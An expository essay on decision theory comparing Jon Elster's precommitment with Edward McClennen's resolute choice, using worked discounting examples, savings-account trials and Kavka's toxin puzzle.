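# Edward McClennen's resolute choice and Jon Elster's precommitment

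## Foreseen changes of mind and three ways to plan for them

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with choices spread over time, where what a person does now determines which options she will have later. One of its central problems is how people should act when they foresee their own changes of mind. Suppose someone resolves to save for retirement but knows that each month, when the money arrives, she will prefer to spend it. She expects to learn nothing relevant in the meantime. What should she do now, and what should she do when the money arrives?

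Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist and philosopher, studied one kind of answer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), in which she binds herself in advance so that the later temptation cannot change what she does. He revised and expanded the book's ideas in three long essays, published together as *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The American philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and in later papers. On his view, a fully rational agent can adopt the best plan and carry it out without binding herself.

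### Ulysses at the mast

The ropes come from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) must sail home past the island of the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, retells the sorceress Circe's advice to Ulysses as a series of decision problems, each with more options than the last. Sailors who have never heard of the Sirens see only a short route past the island and a long detour. Circe's warning adds a later choice between sailing on after hearing the song and lingering until death. No sailor so far has had the willpower to sail on, so someone who knew only this much would take the detour and arrive late. Circe then says the short route is safe if the whole crew stop their ears with wax. To let Ulysses hear the song as well, she finally suggests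 that he put wax only in the rowers' ears and have them tie him to the mast, pulling the ropes tighter if he begs for release.

Ulysses does beg to be released, and the crew row on because he had earlier ordered them to ignore any such plea. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with a book by Elster, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Most writers on the subject side with the Ulysses who gives the first order. That is easy in Homer's story, where obeying the second order would lead to his death. The choice is harder when the later self only wants to spend some money.

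In a note in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) also distinguishes two readings of the story. In the first, the song overpowers Ulysses' will from outside, as a physically addictive drug might, and Ulysses is sensible to take precautions if he expects this. In the second, the song stands for an ordinary shift of preference. Ulysses adopts a plan, learns nothing new, and departs from the plan because at each point he works out afresh what he would then like best. McClennen confines his argument to agents of this second kind. Homer's details, such as the bones in the meadow, fit the first reading better, so the most famous example in the subject is a poor test of McClennen's view. An example with money and dates is fairer to both sides.

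### Strotz's formal problem

The economist Robert Strotz gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), an article that later writers usually date to 1956. He opens with the lines in which Ulysses orders the crew to tighten his bonds, then considers a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to spread over a period. She picks the plan that looks best today. Strotz asks whether she will keep to it if she is free to reconsider and her means and desires turn out as she expected.

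In general she will not, because of how she discounts the future. Strotz separates two grounds for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. One is its calendar date. Champagne on 26 September may matter more to him because that is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. The other is its distance from the present, and this weight changes every day as the pleasure gets closer.

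Suppose λ(d) is the weight that the consumer gives to a pleasure d days away. Her best plan at the outset spreads the stock so that λ(t) times the marginal utility of consumption (the extra satisfaction from a little more) is the same at every date t. Otherwise, she could gain by moving consumption from one date to another. When she reconsiders on day s, the weights have shifted to λ(t − s), and her best plan must equalise λ(t − s) times marginal utility over the remaining dates. A single plan can meet both conditions only if the ratio of λ(t) to λ(t − s) is the same for every remaining date. Strotz shows that this holds for all s only in what he calls the harmony case, where λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so each further day of delay shrinks a pleasure's weight by the same proportion. Any other way of discounting by distance gives the consumer reason to abandon her plans.

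A consumer who fails to notice this is Strotz's "spendthrift", who keeps making plans and breaking them. One who does notice has two strategies. She can precommit, by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them, or she can use what Strotz calls consistent planning and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz saw precommitment in Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, in joining the army, and in his own habit of taking a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, even though he lost interest by doing so. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. He suggested that people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will make sacrifices to keep open the options that precommitment would close.

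In "Connections", the chapter on earlier work in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen credits Strotz's article with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice. McClennen added the third approach, resolute choice.

### A preference that reverses on day 8

A preference reversal is a change in which option an agent prefers as time passes, without any new information. A small calculation is enough to produce one. Suppose that an agent values a future reward at

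value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

and that she can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13. On day 0 the smaller reward is ten days off and worth 50/11, or 4.55. The larger is thirteen days off and worth 100/14, or 7.14. She prefers to wait for the 100. On day 10 the 50 is there for the taking and worth its full 50, while the 100 is still three days away and worth 100/4, or 25. Now she prefers the 50, by a wide margin. Nobody has told her anything, and neither reward has changed.

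| Day | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 | 90 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 7.14 | 6.43 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 11.11 | 10.00 |
| 7 | 12.50 | 14.29 | 12.86 |
| 8 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 15.00 |
| 9 | 25.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 |
| 10 | 50.00 | 25.00 | 22.50 |

The switch comes at day 8, when the rewards are two and five days away and 50/3 equals 100/6. Under this formula, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces it by only about 8 per cent. The switch happens because the smaller reward reaches the steep part of the curve first as both draw near.

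In Strotz's harmony case, by contrast, the agent never changes her mind, whether she is patient or impatient. If each day of delay multiplies value by a constant k, the larger reward is worth 2k³ times the smaller on every day up to day 10. With k at 0.9, that ratio is about 1.46, so she always prefers to wait. With k at 0.7, it is about 0.69, and she always prefers the 50.

The formula is a simple case of hyperbolic discounting, in which a constant for the agent's impatience multiplies the delay. The constant here is 1, which is very steep for someone choosing between sums of money and is used only to keep the arithmetic easy. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, reports that experiments have largely supported the hyperbolic account in animals, and in people who choose spontaneously, without calculating. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility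 Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, likewise takes the experimental evidence to favour a hyperbolic curve over a constant rate. Many economists prefer a variant in which the agent discounts at a steady rate until a reward is imminent, when its value jumps. In that variant the reversal comes at the last moment instead of on day 8, but the agent faces the same problem of what to do about it.

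The problem does not depend on discounting either. McClennen's own version uses no numbers. In it, an agent prefers one outcome to another at the start but, for any reason, has the opposite preference when making the second choice.

### Three choosers and a device

Suppose the agent can also sign an agreement on day 0 that makes it impossible to take the 50 but reduces the larger reward, due on day 13, from 100 to 90. McClennen's version of this device is a person who, for a fee, carries out written instructions that the client cannot revoke. Three kinds of chooser will respond differently to the agreement.

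Myopic choice means adopting the plan that looks best now without asking whether one will later carry it out. The myopic chooser sees in the top row of the table that 100 on day 13 is worth most, and plans to wait. She turns the device down because she sees no reason to give up 10 for something she already intends to do. On day 10 she takes the 50. McClennen points out that a person who saves for next Christmas can look well ahead in the everyday sense and still be myopic in this one, if she doesn't take into account that she will later want to raid the savings.

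Sophisticated choice means predicting what one will later prefer and choosing only among plans one will then carry out. The sophisticated chooser works backwards from day 10. She will take the 50 then if she can, so she rules out waiting unaided for the 100, however good that plan looks. That leaves 50 on day 10, now worth 4.55 to her, and 90 on day 13, now worth 6.43. She signs and gets 90. She would sign even if the device cost 36. But she must sign in time, because by day 8 she will prefer the 50 to the 90 and no longer want the device. On day 10 she will wish she had never signed, just as Ulysses strains at the ropes.

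Her foresight helps her only because the device exists. Without the device, she would correctly predict that she would take the 50, then take it and end up where the myopic chooser does. She could not rearrange anything to avoid this. Strotz's consistent planner is often in a better position, since a consumer with a stock to spread over time can usually rearrange her spending to allow for her later self. A sailor who can take the detour is also in a better position.

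Resolute choice means adopting the best plan and then carrying it out as long as events unfold as expected, even if one would choose differently when starting afresh. The resolute chooser plans to wait, declines the device, leaves the 50 alone on day 10 and collects 100 on day 13. If she heard on day 9 that whoever owed her the 100 had gone bankrupt, resoluteness would not require her to wait for it. It rules out only reconsideration prompted by the passage of time alone. According to McClennen, the resolute chooser fits her later choice to the plan she has already made, whereas the sophisticated chooser fits her present plan to the choice she predicts she will make later.

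The myopic chooser ends with 50, the sophisticated chooser with 90 and the resolute chooser with 100. Even by the values of day 10, waiting unaided (25) beats waiting under the agreement (22.50), and McClennen builds his case for resoluteness on this fact. But the ranking alone proves little, because it assumes that anyone can get the resolute chooser's result. On day 10 she can take the 50, which she values at twice what she is waiting for, so we still need to explain why she doesn't take it.

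Strotz thought it was not rational to keep obeying a plan merely because it was best when viewed from an earlier date, since the person who wakes up on day 10 is "a different person with a new discount function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent can even choose against her preferences for the sake of an earlier plan, which "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If the agent cares about keeping to her plans, that concern belongs in her valuation of the outcomes. On day 10 she would then value waiting as planned at more than 50, and her preference would not have reversed.

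McClennen rejects both objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) groups him with the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, who hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even when the plan changes no payoffs. The dispute is about whether a person can leave the 50 on the table while still preferring it, and whether doing so would be rational.

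## Elster's case for binding oneself

Elster writes for people who cannot count on themselves to resist temptation. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he describes Ulysses' predicament as "being weak and knowing it". A fully rational person could have decided to sail past the Sirens and done so without ropes. Ulysses could not, but he wasn't helpless against his desires either. He foresaw the trouble and had himself tied to the mast, which achieved the rational result indirectly. Elster calls this imperfect or "second-best" rationality, and he thought philosophers and social scientists had almost entirely neglected it.

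Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, uses both terms again and distinguishes second-best rationality from simple learning. A gambler who understands that past rolls of the dice don't affect future ones no longer tends to make that mistake and needs no precautions against it. Second-best rationality is for tendencies that persist even in people who understand them. The name fits the agent who signs the agreement on day 0, because that agent settles for 90 instead of 100.

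### What counts as binding oneself

Elster's 1979 book gives five conditions for binding oneself rather than a one-sentence definition. Rothwell (2025) quotes them in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions and commitment. A convenient test case is a saver who in January opens a Christmas Club, a savings account that pays no interest and allows no withdrawals before Christmas.

1. She acts now in order to make a particular later choice more likely. The saver wants the money to be there in December. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home may also smoke less that day, but she has not bound herself, because she did not leave them behind for that purpose.
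2. If her act changes her later options, the new set must not include the whole of the old one. The saver can no longer spend the money in November. This condition excludes ordinary investment, where someone gives up something now to have more to choose from later.
3. Her act sets up a causal process in the outside world. Here the bank will refuse withdrawals. A private resolution to leave the money alone does not qualify, and Elster classes such resolutions as "decisions to decide".
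4. The act meets less resistance than the later choice would have met without it. Opening an account in January is easy, while leaving cash untouched in November is hard.
5. She does something, as opposed to merely refraining. Elster's reason is that people who prefer to stay in a situation might never have chosen to enter it. An adult who accepts the morals her parents taught her has not thereby bound herself to them.

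The demand for an outside process rules out what McClennen's resolute chooser relies on. Elster's reason for this demand is mainly practical. He accepts that resolutions sometimes work, but someone who has broken the same one many times has good evidence that she will break it again. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, also attributes to him a deeper doubt about whether anyone can choose against her present preference.

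It is less clear what counts as an outside process. Rothwell considers an objection from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about a drinker who gives her car keys to a friend. Waldron says that no causal mechanism keeps her from driving at midnight. She depends on the friend's promise to keep the keys and on the friend's judgement when she asks for them back. Rothwell replies that the drinker wanted to lose control over what happens at midnight, so it is odd to complain that she has lost it. This reply seems right, because a friend who refuses to return the keys is as much an outside obstacle to the drinker as a locked door.

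Still, the arrangement depends on how reliable the friend is. Elster tells how the poet Samuel Coleridge, trying to give up opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops. When the man did his job, Coleridge announced an emergency, told him to forget earlier instructions and threatened to sue him for assault. Elster concludes that helpers need to be independent of the person who instructs them, or that person can cancel the order.

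Verbeek condenses Elster's definition and makes two complaints about it. In his version, the agent's act leaves her with only some of the options she would otherwise have had, and binding is easier than making the later choice unaided. His first complaint is that the relative difficulty is irrelevant, since a rope holds just as well if it was hard to tie. That is a fair point about what binding is, but Elster's condition still makes sense as a test of whether binding will help. A smoker who lacks the willpower to quit will hardly benefit from a training programme that takes as much willpower as quitting.

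The other complaint is that the definition excludes acts that also open new options. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker whose friends will call him into a bar named the Sirens on his way home. If he attends an evening lecture to avoid them, he loses the bar and gains the lecture. Verbeek thinks this should count as commitment. It should, and the 1979 wording already allows it, because that wording excludes only new sets of options that contain all the old ones, and the new set here lacks the bar. Verbeek's objection therefore applies only to his own stricter paraphrase. The agreement on day 0 would not count as commitment under that paraphrase either, since it replaces the 50 and the 100 with a new reward of 90.

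### Changing oneself

Elster's 1979 list of methods for binding oneself begins with changing one's options. A smoker can make cigarettes physically unavailable by going for a long walk in the mountains, or she can tell her friends that she is quitting, so that she can no longer smoke without sarcastic comments. The list also includes changing one's character, either by strengthening willpower in general or by altering one particular desire. Finally, people can change the information they act on, by acquiring new beliefs or by avoiding sights that set off a craving.

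Elster thought the most important of these were probably changing the rewards and altering a particular desire. Making an option physically impossible is often impractical or too costly. A general increase in willpower would often be more than the problem requires, and someone who could manage it might not have the problem. In most everyday cases he recommends a combination. The smoker tells her friends, and the prospect of their comments keeps her from smoking long enough for not smoking to become a habit. She may then no longer need their help.

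Elster is more sceptical about purely mental techniques. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, he describes cycling home up a steep hill from the university where he taught and being tempted, partway up, to walk just for that day. He stayed on the bike by telling himself that if he gave in today, he would give in every day after that, which made the choice one between always riding and always walking.

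Ainslie has studied this bundling of choices at length, and Elster shows why it can work with a calculation that uses the same discount formula as the worked example above. Suppose someone can have 3 now or 10 after three periods, and will face the same choice again six periods from now. If she considers only the first choice, she takes the 3, because the 10 is worth 10/4, or 2.5. If she treats the two choices as a package, she waits, because the large rewards are worth 10/4 + 10/10, or 3.5, and the small ones are worth 3 + 3/7, or about 3.43.

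But a third plan is better than either, since taking the 3 today and the 10 next time is worth 4. Bundling works only if she believes that giving in today means giving in next time as well, and Elster thinks this belief is usually false. If he was able to stay on the bike today and got off anyway, he will be just as able to stay on it tomorrow. Riding today does keep his legs strong for tomorrow, but apart from such exceptions he calls the reasoning magical thinking, and says that people use one form of irrationality to fight another.

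Private rules have other drawbacks. Those that allow exceptions tend to erode. People who resolve not to drink before dinner start dining earlier, and Immanuel Kant, who allowed himself one pipe after breakfast, bought bigger and bigger pipes. A rule of "never" is easier to keep, although nobody can apply it to food. Strict rules can also make people absurdly rigid. Elster imagines someone walking five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush, for fear that missing one evening of brushing might lead to missing more. He says such a rule may do more harm than the weakness it was meant to control.

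Foresight by itself is not always useful either. Suppose a bottle of wine will give its owner 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year or 9 the year after. Under the same formula, a naive owner plans to wait for the 9, but changes her mind after a year and drinks it for 5. A sophisticated owner knows that she would not wait for the 9. Since the 5 is worth only 2.5 to her now, she opens the bottle at once and gets 2.75. The naive owner ends up with more pleasure. But if the sophisticated owner can have the wine merchant store the bottle until the third year, she can get the 9.

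### Reasons and devices

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. He recognises five reasons, and the opening essay, *Ulysses Revisited*, deals with four that apply to individuals. One is passion, which for Elster includes intoxication as well as anger and fear. Another is hyperbolic discounting, the source of the reversal on day 8. A third is strategic time-inconsistency, where a threat or promise would be useful now, but the person will have no reason to carry it out when the time comes. The fourth is preference change, as when a student fears that she will lose her ideals in middle age. The remaining reason, self-interest, matters most in politics.

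These reasons can be hard to tell apart in practice. A smoker's resolution may collapse because of how she discounts the future or because she sees someone else light up. The cause affects which precommitment device would help. Someone who craves dessert when she sees it should choose a restaurant without a dessert trolley, while someone who discounts hyperbolically should choose one where guests order dessert at the start of the meal.

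Elster lists eight devices. Most of the examples below come from *Explaining Social Behavior*.

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate options | Saving in a Christmas Club |
| Impose costs | Authorising the dentist to charge double for a missed appointment |
| Create rewards | Paying a gym double in advance and getting part of it back at each visit |
| Create delays | Keeping the drink in a safe with a timer |
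| Change preferences | Taking a pill that dulls the appetite |
| Invest in bargaining power | Building up stock before wage talks, so that a strike would do less damage |
| Induce ignorance | Avoiding the restaurant with the dessert trolley |
| Induce passion | Working up one's anger in order not to back down |

Anger thus appears in the scheme twice, as something people guard against and as something they use to get their way.

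Some arrangements combine several precommitment devices. At a cocaine addiction centre in Denver, doctors could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking the board to revoke their licences. The centre would post the letter if they tested positive. Doctors could withdraw with two weeks' notice, but if they cancelled the notice, they had to start the two weeks again. Elster reports that many gave notice and none went through with it. A Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irreversibly to three weeks in a psychiatric institution, but gives its doctors only the right to keep them there, not the duty. Elster says the system does not seem to work, and suggests that patients would need to be able to sue a hospital that let them out early at their own request.

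In 1979 Elster also suggested that constitutions and periodic elections might be ways for an electorate to bind itself. Elster (2000) takes this back in *Preface and Acknowledgments* because he had come to think that people in politics mostly try to bind others. He adds in the book that a society usually has nothing outside itself to enforce the bond.

### Two savings trials

Elster's examples show that people bind themselves, but without a comparison group they cannot show how those people would have fared otherwise. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a Philippine bank and a month later offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a goal date or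 amount. Of the 710, 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted.

Ashraf and colleagues found that after twelve months, average savings balances among clients offered the account, including those who turned it down, had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group. The initial survey had asked clients hypothetical questions about smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Some women were more patient when both dates lay in the future than when one of the sums was available immediately, and they were significantly more likely to open an account. This pattern produces preference reversals, so the account attracted some of the people it was meant for.

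The large majority who refused are harder to interpret. Some may have had no self-control problem, or no money to spare. Myopic and resolute choosers would both have refused too. It is also not entirely clear why the account succeeded. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances after the offer. For them, the account may have protected the money from their husbands as much as from their own later wishes.

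A later trial in the Philippines had a less happy result. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied a bank account in which clients committed to regular deposits, setting a goal, a date, a weekly instalment and their own penalty for default. If they fell three or more deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty. Of the 913 people on low incomes in the sample, a random selection were offered the account. The offer greatly increased bank savings on average, but 55 per cent of the clients who took the account defaulted and lost money.

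Among other differences, the first account stopped people from taking money out, while the second also required them to keep paying in, which is difficult on a low income even with perfect self-control. John suggests that many clients misjudged themselves and chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

The agent from the worked example could make the same mistake. Suppose that on day 0 she agrees to pay a penalty if she takes the 50. On day 10, waiting for the 100 will be worth 25 to her, so only a penalty above 25 will stop her. But suppose she underestimates her impatience, expects waiting to be worth 40, and so thinks a penalty of 15 is more than enough. On day 10 she takes the 50, pays the 15 and is left with 35, while the myopic chooser keeps all 50.

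## McClennen's case for carrying out the plan unbound

Even a device that works leaves the agent with less than she could have had. The agent who signs the agreement gets 90, although she could have got 100 by simply waiting. McClennen thinks a fully rational person need not accept this loss. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, he traces the standard case for accepting it to a single principle, which he rejects.

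### Two choices and three premises

McClennen uses a small decision tree. At the first choice point, the agent either stops and takes a middling outcome or goes on to a second choice. The second choice is between the outcome she liked best at the start and the one she liked least, but by then her preference between those two has reversed. In the running example, she stops by signing the agreement, which gets her 90. If she declines it, she goes on to day 10, when she either waits for the 100 or takes the 50.

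According to the orthodox argument, the agent cannot get the 100. It has three premises:

1. She should choose according to her preferences among outcomes.
2. What she chooses at a later point must match what she would choose if that point were the start of a new problem. This is the principle of separability.
3. She should adopt only plans that she will carry out.

The first premise does not settle what she should do on day 10, because she preferred the 100 on day 0 and now prefers the 50. Separability requires her to act on the later preference. Someone who first met the two rewards on day 10 would take the 50, so she must take it too. The third premise then rules out the plan of waiting unaided, and the best plan left is to sign.

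A person who accepts separability decides afresh what to do at every point, even when she has learned nothing new, though she may still care a great deal about the distant future. McClennen objects that she therefore cannot cooperate with her later self. She can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it.

McClennen keeps the first and third premises. He agrees that an agent's plans and actions should match, but argues that she can also achieve this by fitting her later choice to her plan, and that only separability rules this out.

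Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, uses conditions from McClennen's 1990 book to show that each kind of chooser violates a plausible condition. The myopic chooser abandons a plan she had accepted, and the resolute chooser violates separability. The sophisticated chooser violates the less obvious condition that it should not matter whether she reaches an outcome by one choice or several. If she could pick among the 50, the 90 and the 100 in a single choice on day 0, she would pick the 100. She settles for the 90 only because she has to choose among the same outcomes in two steps.

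### Arguments for separability

One defence of separability, from the theory of action, is that only a person's present preferences can move her to act, not those she held ten days ago. McClennen replies that she may now prefer to do what she earlier intended. But he does not want to rely on this reply, since it would cover only people who like keeping to their plans. He needs to show that a past decision can give someone a reason to act, whatever her tastes.

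Separability requires a choice made in the middle of a plan to agree with the choice the person would make from scratch. Other theorists regard this as a basic form of consistency, but McClennen asks why choices have to meet this requirement. If the answer is intuition, he says, forty years of debate have shown that many people have the opposite intuition.

A better defence of separability would show that people who reject it end up worse off. Theorists argue this way against myopic choice. A trader can lead a myopic chooser through a series of exchanges that each look attractive at the time but together are certain to leave her poorer. McClennen accepts this kind of test and uses it to argue against separability.

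### What binding costs

Binding oneself uses up resources. It also reduces the agent's freedom, because other people or things then determine what happens to the agent, and it removes flexibility. If whoever owes the larger reward goes bankrupt on day 9, a resolute agent can still take the 50 on day 10, but an agent who has signed gets nothing.

McClennen concedes that these costs would prove nothing if they were unavoidable, but he claims that a resolute agent avoids them and is better off by the standards of both her earlier and her later self. In the example, waiting unaided is worth more to her than waiting under the agreement, both on day 0 (7.14 against 6.43) and on day 10 (25 against 22.50). The gap grows with the price of the agreement. At a cost of 36, which the sophisticated chooser would still pay, waiting under the agreement is worth only 4.57 on day 0 and 16 on day 10.

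A plan is intrapersonally Pareto efficient if no other plan is better for one of the agent's successive selves and worse for none. Signing fails this test. The economist Menahem Yaari had compared a person's successive selves to players in a game who each choose sensibly but all do worse than if they had cooperated. McClennen sees no reason why a single person should have to accept such a result. If separability were a requirement of reason, a fully rational agent would end up with less money, freedom and flexibility than someone capable of "a special sort of 'irrationality'".

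### The 50 on the table

The comparison with signing leaves out the agent's option of taking the 50 on day 10. This is worth 50 to her then, and every other plan is worse for her later self, so taking the 50 is Pareto-efficient too. The efficiency test rules out signing, but it doesn't settle whether she should wait or give in. The argument still needs a reason why the agent on day 10 should compare waiting only with being bound.

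McClennen answers that an agent needs binding only if she is disposed to give in. If she were disposed to take the 50, she would have known this on day 0 and signed the agreement. The 50 is available to her only because she is not disposed to take it. An agent who foresaw that she would give in would get 90 under the agreement, and even on day 10 the agent who waits prefers waiting unaided to that outcome.

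Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates the reply with a dieter called Irene, who expects to abandon her diet and considers having a dentist wire her jaw shut. When the time comes to diet, she values abandoning the diet at 5, keeping to it at 3 and a wired jaw at 1. Piper suggests Irene can motivate herself by remembering that she has been spared the wired jaw, since "gratitude and relief can be powerful incentives".

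But by then nobody has wired Irene's jaw, and nobody will. She can be grateful for that and still eat the cake. Similarly, the agent did not sign anything on day 0, and taking the 50 on day 10 cannot change that, so she no longer faces whatever loss her disposition to give in would have caused.

McClennen therefore has to judge her whole way of choosing rather than the single act. He points out that decision theorists do this themselves when they advise myopic choosers to become sophisticated. They argue that sophisticated choosers do better, and assume that anyone who understands this can change. McClennen makes the same argument for sophisticated choosers becoming resolute.

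Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, replies that arguments of this type need a fixed standard of what counts as doing better, but in cases of temptation that standard shifts with the agent's preferences. On day 10, the agent would rank "keep to your plans, except today" above "keep to your plans". Thoma directs this point mainly at Gauthier and reads McClennen as making a different argument, in which a person's successive selves cooperate for mutual benefit.

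Thoma doubts that this works either. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. Returning the favour might be nice, but his own aims do not require it. If the selves are one person, that person has changed her mind. A farmer who promised to help his neighbour has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour would rather work alone. For the cooperation to make sense, the later self must be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, yet not so close that her new preference replaces the old one, and Thoma does not see how both could be true.

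The philosopher Natalie Gold offers a solution based on team reasoning, a theory first developed to explain cooperation in groups. In this theory, both individuals and teams can be agents, so a member can ask what her team should do instead of what she should do herself. When the theory is applied to one person over time, the team is the whole person and its members are that person at different times. This explains how willpower could be rational for someone who thinks as part of that team, but the agent on day 10 may not think that way.

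Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, compares her to a family that shares its assets but lets each member decide what to spend. The family may lose money even though each member acts rationally. Closer coordination would be desirable, but rationality does not require it of any one member. Rabinowicz concludes that resoluteness is also desirable but not rationally required. This seems about right. McClennen shows that people who can be resolute have good reason to want to be, but that does not make it irrational to take the 50 once it is available.

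It is also unclear how resolve works. Rabinowicz notes that McClennen considered three possibilities in a 1997 paper. Adopting a plan might change the agent's preferences, it might make departing from the plan unfeasible, or the agent might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. He expected the answer to combine these, but admitted he had not found a fully satisfactory account.

### Resolve, stubbornness and tyranny

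For McClennen, resolve differs from stubbornness because new information can release the agent from her plan. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, is stricter in one respect. He argues that it may be reasonable not to reopen a decision even after learning something relevant, because reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans. For example, someone who arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost a little more than expected might choose a concert if she started from scratch, but the gain may not be worth the trouble of thinking it through.

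McClennen also accepts that the case for resoluteness is weaker for an agent who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally. In the example, if the agent declines the agreement, she gets an outcome worth 7.14 on day 0 if she holds out and 4.55 if she gives in. Signing gives her 6.43 for certain. Judged by expected value, she should sign if she thinks the chance of giving in is more than about 27 per cent.

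A strong-willed person might also use resolve to impose her present wishes on a later self who gets nothing in return. McClennen calls this tyranny and defends resolve only as a form of cooperation, in which both selves prefer the resolute plan to what they would otherwise get. As Verbeek notes, McClennen counts an outcome as best only if the earlier and later selves can agree on it.

Because of this restriction, the efficiency argument does not support resolve when there is no agreement to sign. The sophisticated chooser then takes the 50 on day 10, which is what her later self prefers. Waiting would raise the value as judged on day 0 from 4.55 to 7.14, but lower it as judged on day 10 from 50 to 25, so the later self gains nothing from resolve. The argument works only where the agent would otherwise do something that both selves like less, such as paying for a device or taking a long detour,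 and much ordinary temptation does not meet that condition.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that allows no precommitment devices. Mele (1992) quotes its terms in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to keep the money. Under Kavka's rules, you may not arrange outside incentives for drinking or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

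Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, whether they get the money will already be settled, and drinking will only make them ill. Someone who expects not to drink the toxin cannot sincerely intend at midnight to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to, and Gauthier and McClennen are the most prominent dissenters.

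The efficiency argument suits this case better than ordinary temptation. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink, so she cannot intend to and gets nothing. A resolute chooser gets the million and a day's illness, which she prefers to nothing both at midnight and the next afternoon. In the afternoon she would like the million without the illness even more. But if she were disposed not to drink, and knew it, she would never have got the million.

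Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, also thinks it rational to drink. In his version, you are due to drink at eight in the morning. He imagines that you could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight. A wretched night and a day's illness would be worth enduring for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink and spare yourself the night. He rejects the objection that making up your mind is rational but drinking is not, because it leaves rational people having to outwit their own rationality.

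Gauthier thinks that when the time comes to act on a commitment, people should ask whether honouring it will leave them better off than if they had never made one. Someone who promises to meet a friend whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for something worth that much to her should pay, even if she later realises the seller would have taken $50.

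Drinking the toxin passes this test. Thoma shows that the test can also be applied to private resolutions. If the agreement had been available, waiting on day 10 passes, because without her resolution the agent would have signed it, and 25 is better than 22.50. Thoma adds that Gauthier later doubted whether his account extends to temptation, since people do not relate to their earlier selves as they do to others.

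Verbeek sees a problem with using the puzzle as evidence for resoluteness, because the billionaire rewards a way of choosing regardless of what the person then chooses. A critic can say that this shows only that people benefit from believing resoluteness is rational, which is a poor reason to think the belief is true. Gauthier answers that actions have no standard comparable to truth, so ways of deliberating can be judged only by how well they serve the agent's aims. Verbeek is not persuaded by this contrast between action and belief.

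Bratman accepts that people can rationally resist temptation, but not that they should drink the toxin. He adds a no-regret condition. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it requires that you would be glad at the end of the plan if you stuck to your resolution, and would regret it if you didn't. Someone who drinks the toxin will not be glad she did, because she would have had the money anyway, and she would not regret leaving it alone.

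The condition gives a different result in an example from Bratman's *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005). A diner has resolved to drink one glass of wine so that she can work afterwards, but halfway through dinner she would rather have a second, just this once. Bratman thinks a present judgement should normally override an earlier policy, and he calls denying this "policy worship". But the diner knows she would regret drinking the second glass and be glad if she refused it. Bratman argues that this knowledge can deprive her present judgement of its usual authority.

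The three accounts give different advice in the cases considered so far:

| Case | McClennen's efficiency argument | Gauthier's 1994 test | Bratman's no-regret condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, agreement had been available | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Day 10, no agreement available | No support for waiting | No support for waiting | Wait |
| Toxin puzzle | Drink | Drink | No support for drinking |

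The entries for Bratman assume that on day 13 the agent would be glad to have waited and sorry if she had not. His account therefore covers ordinary temptation, which the other two do not, but only if she cares on day 10 about how she will feel on day 13. Bratman says that people who make plans normally identify with their later point of view. If she does not, Thoma's doubt about McClennen also applies to Bratman, because a requirement to serve preferences she neither has now nor cares about does not seem to be a requirement to pursue her own ends effectively.

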